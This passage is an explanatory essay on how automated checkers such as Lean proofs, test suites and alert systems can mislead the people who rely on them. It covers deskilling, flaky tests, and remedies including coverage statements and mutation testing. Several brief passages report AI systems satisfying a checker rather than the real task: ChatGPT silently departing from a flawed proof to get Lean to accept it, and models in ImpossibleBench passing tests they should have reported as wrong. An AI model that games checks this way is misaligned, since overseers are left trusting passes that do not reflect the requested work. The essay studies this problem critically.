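They demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that instead used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean pass as support for the original argument would have believed a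 false calculation.

The chatbot had followed only the half of its instructions that Lean could check. In a typical setup, the AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem. The kernel does not compare the proof with the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the AI can get its proof accepted only by departing from the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in a much more important result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can "blow up", or break down after a finite time, when an external force acts on the fluid. It published a Lean proof alongside the paper.

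One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which estimates the size of the solution to a simpler equation. Let ‖F‖ₘ measure the size of a function F and its derivatives up to order m, and let N⁻¹F be the solution produced by F. The paper and the closest Lean theorems give different bounds:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The paper's bound is stronger because it needs information about four additional derivatives of F instead of five.

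The difference comes from how the two proofs sum an infinite series. Both break F into waves of different frequencies. Each additional derivative of F makes the estimated contributions of the high frequencies shrink faster by one power of the frequency, and solving the equation loses one power. With four additional derivatives, the contributions shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough for the series to have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, so it needs a fifth derivative. This means that Lean verified a weaker estimate than the one in the paper. The mismatch is no reason to think the paper's lemma is false, because both series have finite sums.

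The second difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in a bound on the effect of pressure, used to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean version has an extra term that measures how sharply the difference between the two velocities varies in space. The Lean proof also reaches the bound by a different argument, so it does not include the paper's argument for this step.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI had described its Lean files as formal versions of "the results presented in" the paper. This description is accurate for the main theorem, but a reader could easily take it to cover every lemma.

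The Lean proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up, but a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 would need to check the written argument or find another proof. Bastounis and colleagues also point out that mathematicians value a proof for its ideas, and millions of lines of Lean are a poor way to learn them. In the article on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

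### Can any translation be trusted?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result about autoformalisation, though it is narrower than their summary that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if n exists. For the equation x + y − n = 0, it does not, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean still accepts a natural-looking translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and the proof is valid even though the textbook's n and r are undefined.

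There are infinitely many such equations with at least ten variables, counting n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell for all of them whether n exists. This would remain true even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. More complicated definitions make the task harder, without limit. An AI that always either gave a faithful translation or correctly refused would have to solve all these problems, so no such AI can exist.

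The theorem therefore rules out a translator that is right in every case, but it allows one that translates many statements faithfully and reports when it cannot decide. It also doesn't make any particular statement impossible to judge, because an expert can use any argument that works for that statement. For x + y − n = 0, for example, one line shows that n does not exist. The expert may still miss something, such as the value Lean returns for an empty set, or may meet a definition that depends on an unsolved problem. The theorem gives no estimate of how often either happens.

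People and AI could find the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing the two texts, so the mismatches did not arise from this kind of impossibility. Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual work as delicate and highly time-consuming, but when they told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes.

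## Losing the skill to interpret a failed check

When Lean rejects every attempt to prove the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, the mistake is in the statement, not the proofs. A failed check shows only that the work and the checked property do not match, and someone still has to find out why.

A failed check can mean that the work is wrong, the specification is wrong, the checker or its environment is faulty, or the problem is real but does not matter. Interpreting the failure means working out which is true and choosing the right response.

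### One failed test, four causes

Suppose the developer of the payment service hears about the late confirmation and writes a test for it. The test places one order, makes the simulated provider charge the customer but reply too late, and then counts the charges:

```python
def test_late_confirmation():
    provider = SimulatedProvider(first_reply="late")
    place_order(provider)
    assert provider.number_of_charges() == 1
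```

The test fails because the simulated provider has recorded two charges. The table gives four possible explanations.

| Cause | Where the extra charge came from | Right response | Damage from editing until the test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is wrong | The retry has no idempotency key, so the provider treats it as a new payment | Add the key | Changing the expected number to 2 leaves customers paying twice |
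| The specification is wrong | The shop now charges separately for goods and delivery | Confirm the new rule, then test that the shop charges for each once | Forcing the code to make a single charge leaves the delivery unpaid |
| The checker is faulty | The simulated provider ignores idempotency keys, unlike the real one | Correct the simulation | Removing the retry makes real payments fail whenever the connection drops |
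| The problem does not matter | The code runs only in a demonstration shop, where no money changes hands | Record the decision to leave it | Changing the expected number to 2 makes the code look safe to someone who later reuses it in the real shop |

Changing the expected number from 1 to 2 would make the test pass in all four cases. If the shop does charge separately for delivery, 2 is the right number. But the edited test would also pass if the shop charged twice for the goods and never for the delivery.

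To tell the cases apart, the developer has to look at the requests behind the two charges. Different amounts suggest the shop is charging for two things. If the amounts are the same, a missing key points to the retry loop, while identical keys point to the simulation. Whether the extra charge matters depends on where the code runs, which the developer may have to ask a colleague about.

When a check fails, the checker may be wrong, but people can easily assume that the fault is in the work. In the letter experiment, students changed correct sentences because Word had flagged them. AI agents can make a similar mistake. In ImpossibleBench, models passed tests that they should have reported as wrong.

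### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it is older than AI coding tools. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the operators of an industrial plant when computers take over its routine control. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. Applied to automated checkers, her argument has three premises:

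1. People need practice to keep the skill of interpreting failures.
2. Checkers, and the AI agents that repair what the checkers flag, reduce that practice.
3. The failures that still reach a person are rarer and harder.

If all three hold, people become less able to interpret failures just as the remaining failures demand more skill.

Bainbridge drew on the psychology of memory to argue that operators need practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and operators develop their knowledge of a plant only by applying that knowledge and seeing the results. An experienced operator may therefore become an inexperienced one after a long time watching a computer run the plant. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

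The claim that checkers reduce practice is less certain. A computer that controls a plant corrects most disturbances itself, but a checker only reports a problem and leaves the repair to someone else. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience through their normal work. By the same reasoning, a test suite that fails several times a day could give a programmer more practice at interpreting failures than working without one.

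Programmers lose that practice if an agent reads the failure and changes the code before they look at it. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), a study based on interviews and a survey, reports that some developers learn less about debugging because they "just throw the error" to ChatGPT. In the survey, 87 respondents worried that learning with AI would leave them with poor problem-solving skills. Others had found that correcting the AI's suggestions also took creative problem-solving, so some of the practice may change form instead of disappearing.

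Bainbridge argued that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. A coding agent might likewise add a missing idempotency key and leave the programmer with the failures it could not explain. But some questions agents leave to people are easy for the right person. The shop's owner knows whether the shop charges separately for delivery and doesn't need debugging skills to answer.

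Programmers also usually have more time than Bainbridge's operators, some of whom had only seconds or minutes to act. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A programmer with a failed test can usually look things up or ask an AI for a diagnosis, as the mathematicians who examined the Navier–Stokes proof did. The programmer must still judge whether the diagnosis is right, which is easier if the AI points to evidence such as the two payment requests.

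Bainbridge's argument therefore applies best to someone who hands nearly every failure to an agent and then must handle a difficult one alone, and much less to someone who uses a checker but fixes the errors personally.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to write two short Python programs with Trio, a library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running one function while another waits. The researchers randomly gave half the programmers an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Both groups had instructions and web search.

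Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could be due to chance.

The widest gap was on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suggest that people without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors were simple typing mistakes, but fixing others required understanding Trio. For instance, Python might warn that the program had never waited for a function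 to finish, and the programmer then had to learn how Trio starts functions and waits for them.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied access to AI, not the number of errors. People with the assistant also spent less time writing code, which could have reduced their learning in other ways.

Both groups could run their code and see the error messages, so automated checking cannot explain why the AI group learned less. The groups differed in who did the work that led to the errors and the repairs. Seven people in the AI group asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed errors themselves. They averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, almost as much as the group without AI. Four people who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code averaged 24 per cent. These subgroups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the weaker programmers may have asked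 for more help.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It shows that people can fail to learn a skill when AI does much of the work, but not whether they would lose a skill they already had. The assistant used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less human involvement to reduce learning further, but they did not test this.

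Keeping people from using AI was hard even in an experiment. In two early trial runs, 35 per cent and about 25 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Experienced doctors without their software

Studies of colonoscopy come closer to measuring the loss of an existing skill. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those performed without AI in the three months after.

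The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures but in 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, exposure to AI was still associated with finding fewer adenomas.

Because the study was observational, it cannot show that the AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for example if doctors tended to use the software on those most likely to have them. Seasonal changes or a longer trend could also have contributed. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and adds that even a real decline might be temporary or have causes other than a loss of skill.

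Sánchez found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI, although a Norwegian trial had appeared in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

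| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after its removal than before its introduction. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

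This result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any decline might therefore fade once people go back to working alone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the software, since they found no more growths with it than without it.

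The colonoscopy studies measure how well doctors find growths without help, and none of the doctors had to explain a failed check. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz are closer to that task, but they were about errors in code, so they do not test whether someone can recognise an outdated specification or a faulty simulation. A direct test would present people with failures of all four kinds, before and after several months in which an agent handled most such failures, and record how they responded.

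### Ignoring failures is a different problem

People can also stop investigating failures they still know how to interpret. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on a network connection. In 2016 Google reported that more than one in seven of its tests occasionally failed for reasons unrelated to any change in the code or the tests. About 84 per cent of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Google's engineers quite commonly ignored genuine failures in such tests, which in Meyer's terms is a fall in compliance.

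A survey with 170 responses helps to separate this habit from a loss of skill. In *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2022) asked developers to rate their agreement with eight statements from 0 to 3. Those who encountered flaky tests at least monthly agreed more strongly than the others that such tests made them more likely to ignore failures that might be genuine (2.32 vs. 1.96). But they agreed slightly less that it was hard to tell a genuine failure from a flaky one (1.70 vs. 1.85).

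The developers with the most flaky tests reported disregarding failures more, but they did not report greater difficulty. These are self-reports, and people who rarely investigate a failure may not discover that they have misjudged it. Respondents also ranked "reasons that cannot be precisely determined" as the third most common cause of flaky tests, so they may find it easier to recognise a false alarm than to explain it.

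The most common response to a flaky test was to run it again. Parry and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 75 million build logs in which 47 per cent of the failed builds that developers restarted by hand then passed. A pass on the second attempt encourages developers to keep rerunning tests, but it does not explain the first failure, which may come from an occasional fault in the product itself. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), one engineer described intermittent failures caused by memory problems, which were discovered only after the product had reached customers.

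Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, showed that dismissing every failure of a flaky test can hide many faults. They studied 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's testing system repeats a failed test up to five times and treats the failure as genuine only if every attempt fails. Haben and colleagues trained software to predict which tests were flaky, and 99.2 per cent of the tests it flagged were flaky. But a team that ignored failures of the flagged tests would have missed about 76 per cent of the faults that Chromium's tests had caught.

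Both figures can be true because genuine failures are rare. If a team dismisses 1,000 failures and 992 are harmless, the other eight may still be most of its genuine failures. Tests that were flaky at some point also caught more than a third of the faults, so a test's unreliable history is a poor reason to ignore its latest failure. When the researchers trained the software to judge individual failures instead of tests, it did better, but it still wrongly dismissed 20.3 per cent of the genuine ones, too many for a team to rely on it.

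Medicine has the same problem. Sánchez describes an alert system that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation found that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who ignored every alert would usually be right, but about one in eight of those patients would have sepsis.

A developer who has only learned to ignore failed checks should still be able to diagnose one when a manager insists on it, and removing the flaky tests may be enough to restore the habit of investigating failures. Neither measure would help a developer who no longer knows how the code works and would need practice or training.

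People who never investigate failed checks could still lose the skill to interpret them, because they get no practice. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, developers who often encountered flaky tests were less likely to try to repair them. They may have had too many to repair, and the survey did not measure whether their skills had declined. Flaky tests could even improve the skills of those who do investigate, since a false alarm gives them practice in recognising a faulty test or environment.

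### When checkers teach

An automated checker can also help people learn. It responds within seconds, however often a beginner repeats a mistake, and lets them try again at once. Someone who writes "seperate" and sees it underlined can look up the spelling, retype the word and perhaps remember it next time. If the word processor silently corrects the mistake, the writer may never notice it.

The same difference could explain Shen and Tamkin's results. The programmers who worked without AI kept getting error messages, which they had to understand well enough to make the next attempt, and they learned more about Trio. Using AI does not have to prevent this learning. Two people who let the assistant write their code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, though two people are too few to support a general conclusion.

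There is little evidence that the lessons last. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But this was a retrospective study of only six doctors, so differences in talent or patients could easily have affected the result. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software but had no significant gain after it was removed.

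One reason may be that the software marks a growth before the doctor has to find it. Bainbridge similarly questioned how much control-room operators would learn from computer displays that presented information so well that they did not have to think about it. People are more likely to learn from a checker if they attempt the work first, see the failure soon afterwards and fix it themselves. The feedback must also be accurate. A beginner who gets an error from a flaky test may change correct code, see the test pass by chance and conclude that the change was necessary.

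Even when a checker's feedback is accurate, students learn from it only what the checker covers. A student whose code has to pass a teacher's tests gets plenty of practice at correcting the code, but may never have reason to question the tests. That student could become very good at making tests pass and still be unprepared for a test that fails because the requirements have changed, such as when a shop starts charging separately for delivery.

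## Ways to match reliance to what a check shows

Teaching people to question a checker takes time. A team can more quickly change what the checker shows, when reviewers see it, how the result is worded and how readily the checker raises an alarm. These changes should make reviewers search harder where a pass is weak evidence, without making them repeat work that the checker does well. Most of the relevant experiments studied advice from an AI, such as a suggested answer, so their results may not fully apply to a pass from a checker.

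### Showing the evidence

A green tick shows a verdict without the evidence behind it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three things a screen could show people verifying an AI's answers. They asked 162 Americans to judge facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors so that about 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

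One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The third group read in the instructions that "a different AI" would check each answer, so the explanation resembled a checker's verdict.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
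| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

A perfect judge would have accepted 70 per cent of the answers. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made different kinds of mistake. If exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, the averages imply that people caught about 74 per cent of the wrong answers with the full article, 81 per cent with the passages and only 40 per cent with the explanation. However, people with the passages also rejected more of the correct answers, about 16 per cent compared with 9 per cent for those with the article.

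The comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so it often defended wrong ones. A model told to look for errors might have misled fewer people. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting material. The results therefore apply to people who look at the evidence, which many users don't do when it takes extra clicks.

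Passages may also work less well for complex answers. For short facts, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but three passages could plausibly leave out something a summary should have mentioned.

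A test report could similarly show each test's input and the output it produced. A reader might then notice the median function's mistake, but only if the tests included a list of even length. Showing evidence helps people judge what the checker examined, but they still have to think of the cases it left out.

### Judging before seeing the result

Another remedy is to make people form their own view first. Designers use the term *cognitive forcing* for making users think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

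*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

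When the AI was wrong, people immediately shown its suggestion picked the wrong ingredient it named 64 per cent of the time. The forcing designs reduced this to 48 per cent and raised the share of right choices from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on the same questions. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions.

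Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that high-stakes professions may attract such people, which could make forcing more acceptable there. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short delay.

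Later results have been mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), De Jong, Paananen and colleagues withheld part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest. In one of two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar using suggested corrections. They relied less on wrong suggestions when given partial explanations than when given none, but full explanations worked better than partial ones.

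Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to predict what would happen if a step changed. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After adjusting for individual differences, looking for assumptions was even associated with less accurate judgements than answering no questions. Participants rated the questions about changes as more helpful, so such ratings are a poor guide to what works.

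Requiring someone to approve a result may not make them think about it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with an AI system for reviewing research literature. The system stopped at several points for human approval, yet 22 people reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how many would approve a summary unread.

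The best evidence on checkers comes from the mammography experiment in which people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks.

A software team could ask reviewers to write down what might go wrong before they see the test results. For the payment service, a reviewer might ask what happens if the confirmation arrives late. However, reviewers would sometimes study code that fails its tests anyway. The team could avoid this by sending them only code that has passed, but reviewers would soon realise that everything they receive has passed.

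### Saying what the check examined

Instead of "passed", a checker could display a *coverage statement*, a short description of what it did and did not examine. For the AI-written retry function, it might read:

> In the tests, one call to a simulated payment provider failed, the next succeeded, and the function reported success. The tests did not check whether a customer can pay twice, for example if the provider takes the payment but its confirmation arrives late, and they did not use the real provider. The AI model that wrote the function also wrote the tests, and no person has compared the tests with the requirements.

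The "not examined" list is the most useful part of a checker's statement and the hardest to write. Software can list the tests it ran, but it can't identify missing tests without something to compare them with. If the team has written down that one order must lead to at most one charge, a tool or a person can find that no test covers that rule. If nobody has thought of double charges, the list will probably omit them too. Readers could then still rely too much on the check, by assuming that it covered everything the list leaves out.

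The evidence for such statements is indirect. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as without AI. This suggests that people keep their own judgement more easily when software gives a description than when it gives a recommendation. However, the flags were AI advice about a person and did not state the limits of a check.

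The research on headlines also offers some support, because people stopped treating unmarked headlines as more credible once others carried a "verified" label. Chrome's information panel is a reason for caution, because its message was accurate but still reassured people about an unfamiliar shop. Chrome's developers eventually removed the padlock instead of explaining it better.

Coverage statements also take time to read, and people who see the same paragraph after every change will probably start skipping it. A short note on the coverage gap most relevant to the current change may work better than a complete list.

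### Planting errors to see who finds them

A team can measure how much a pass means by adding errors on purpose and counting how many the checker catches. In *mutation testing*, software makes slightly changed copies of a program, called *mutants*, and runs the tests on each one. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants they catch.

Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers orders of £50 or more free, and all its prices are in whole pounds:

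```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

One test checks that an £80 order is charged nothing, and another that a £20 order is charged £5. The table shows the results for six mutants.

| Change to the function | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| `total >= 50` becomes `total < 50` | Yes |
| The free delivery costs £1 | Yes |
| The £5 delivery costs £6 | Yes |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | No |
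| `total >= 50` becomes `total >= 51` | No, but for whole pounds this duplicates the previous mutant |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 49` | No, but for whole pounds this behaves exactly like the original |

The tests catch three of the six mutants, or 50 per cent. As *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains, duplicates and mutants equivalent to the original reveal no further weakness in the tests, so the score should leave them out. The tests catch three of the remaining four mutants, for a score of 75 per cent. A third test, with an order of exactly £50, would catch the one they miss.

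The third test would not raise line coverage, which was already 100 per cent. Similarly, *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that, of the new tests that caught faults missed by every existing test, about half did not increase line coverage.

A mutation score is a good estimate of a checker's catch rate only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Traditional tools make simple changes such as swapping `>=` for `>`. Language models can generate more realistic faults, and *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites evidence that these often break the same tests as real vulnerabilities. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found that a model planted more useful faults when it could see the existing tests and look for faults they would miss. Such faults are good for improving a test suite, but the resulting score would underestimate the suite's usual catch rate because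 they were chosen as ones the tests were likely to miss.

Mutation testing also treats the current program as correct. Suppose the shop meant to offer free delivery only on orders above £50. The function is then wrong, but a new test that expects free delivery on a £50 order would raise the mutation score to 100 per cent, and it would fail if someone fixed the function.

AI models often write tests that pass on faulty code and would fail on the correct version. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects, keeping only faults that the existing tests missed but another test could detect. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 per cent of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed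 on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent exposed the fault, and many tools would discard those tests because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. The faults were artificial, so these rates may differ for real mistakes.

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's vigilance too. Suppose a team plants 40 faults, the tests catch 30, and a reviewer finds four of the remaining ten. The tests catch 75 per cent of the faults and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of those the tests miss, so six of the 40, or 15 per cent, escape both. The reviewer's 40 per cent is a very rough estimate, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. If the reviewer had found 40 of 100 faults that passed the tests, the range would narrow to between 30 and 50 per cent.

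An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, used planted errors in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, and the researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. A team that planted errors in real work would have to remove them all before they could do harm, and its reviewers might learn to spot the planted kind and neglect others.

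### Adjusting the alarm to the user

Many checkers estimate how likely something is to be an error and raise an alarm when the estimate exceeds a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. Designers often choose one threshold for everyone.

In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) tested whether the best setting for an alerting tool depends on the user and the task. They asked 47 people to edit two easy and two difficult passages with a simulated spell checker. In an easy passage, the sensitive setting flagged all 13 errors but also nine correct words. The selective setting missed six errors and flagged three correct words, so both settings made nine mistakes.

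On the easy passages, the better editors left 30 per cent fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the selective one. The better editors may have found it easier to dismiss false flags, and the sensitive setting avoided the missed errors that had hurt the stronger writers in the letter experiment. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting made almost no difference to the better editors.

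The pattern on the easy passages is uncertain, as it was statistically significant in only one of four analyses, which used different measures of ability and error. There was stronger evidence that the best setting depends on the combination of ability and difficulty, which was significant in three of four analyses.

Of the 35 people who preferred one setting, no clear majority chose the one that had worked better for them. Gadala and colleagues recommend that organisations test each tool on its intended users and typical tasks, which takes time and money. This remedy suits alert systems and AI reviewers, but not ordinary test suites or proof assistants, which have no threshold to adjust.

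### Warnings and practice

A general warning to be careful with every result gives people no reason to doubt a particular one. In the prescribing experiment, for example, an instruction to double-check the system did not prevent omission errors.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) compared general and specific warnings in an experiment with 150 people. A chatbot steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without a warning, people made the choice it favoured in 71.7 per cent of decisions. Briefing people about such tricks beforehand lowered this to about 60 per cent, but with roughly 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. A warning during the conversation lowered it to 53.7 per cent, a significant reduction. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63 per cent, so requiring a reply brought no detectable benefit.

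Software cannot give a specific warning about an unknown false pass, because if it recognised the error, it could report it. It can warn about a known gap in coverage when a change makes that gap relevant. For example, it can warn a reviewer that a change affects payments but no test covers a late confirmation.

People may also learn from seeing a checker fail. Some of the translators who noticed errors that weren't highlighted went back to checking every sentence. Training, however, often shows people a tool at its best. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would find the AI credible. A training course could instead include false passes and reveal them afterwards, although neither study tested whether this would make people more careful for long.

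### How much of the evidence comes from checkers

| Remedy | Evidence from checkers | Evidence from AI advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the evidence | Limited: one group believed a second AI was checking | Irons and colleagues: passages exposed more errors than explanations | More time, and some correct answers rejected |
| Judge first | Mammography: fewer missed cancers | Mixed: a benefit in 2021, no clear one in 2026 | Effort and lower satisfaction |
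| State the coverage | Indirect, from headlines and browser icons | Descriptive flags preserved people's judgement | Someone has to identify the gaps |
| Plant errors | Direct for test suites | Dratsch and colleagues: measured reviewers' vigilance | Many planted errors, all of which need removing |
| Adjust the threshold | Gadala and colleagues: large effects for some users | Not needed | A trial for each tool and group of users |
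| Warn people in general terms | Many errors remained in the prescribing experiment | *AI Watchdog*: no significant effect | Little, but it may create false reassurance |

Findings about AI advice may not fully apply to a pass from an automated checker. Bad advice gives people a wrong answer to examine for flaws, whereas a false pass leaves them with only the original work, and the error could be anywhere in it. Making them think harder about the pass may achieve little unless they also learn where to look. A mutant that survives the tests, such as the one that changes the fee for a £50 order, gives them a specific place to start.

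## Does automated checking remove the verification problem or move it?

A reviewer who knows where a test suite is weak still has to decide what the tests ought to check. Critics of automated checking make the point general. They argue that checkers never remove the work of verification and only move it somewhere else:

1. A checker tests only its checked property.
2. Someone has to judge whether that property is the one the user wants.
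3. This judgement takes skill, and people can get it wrong.
4. Some verification therefore remains, because someone has to verify the property.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't establish how much verification remains. Someone who spends an hour reading a specification instead of a month reading code still has a verification problem, though a much smaller one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish two questions that people must still judge because a proof checker can't answer them: whether the formal model matches the real program, and whether the specification captures what people want. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of judgement, but the distinction is sound. CrowdStrike's validator, for example, checked the rule file against a definition that did not match the software on customers' computers.

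Some requirements are hard to express as properties that a tool can check. TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next, can express the property that two traffic lights are never green together. But Wayne (2026), who teaches and promotes the language, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that it cannot express every property people care about.

### Critics from 1979 and 1988

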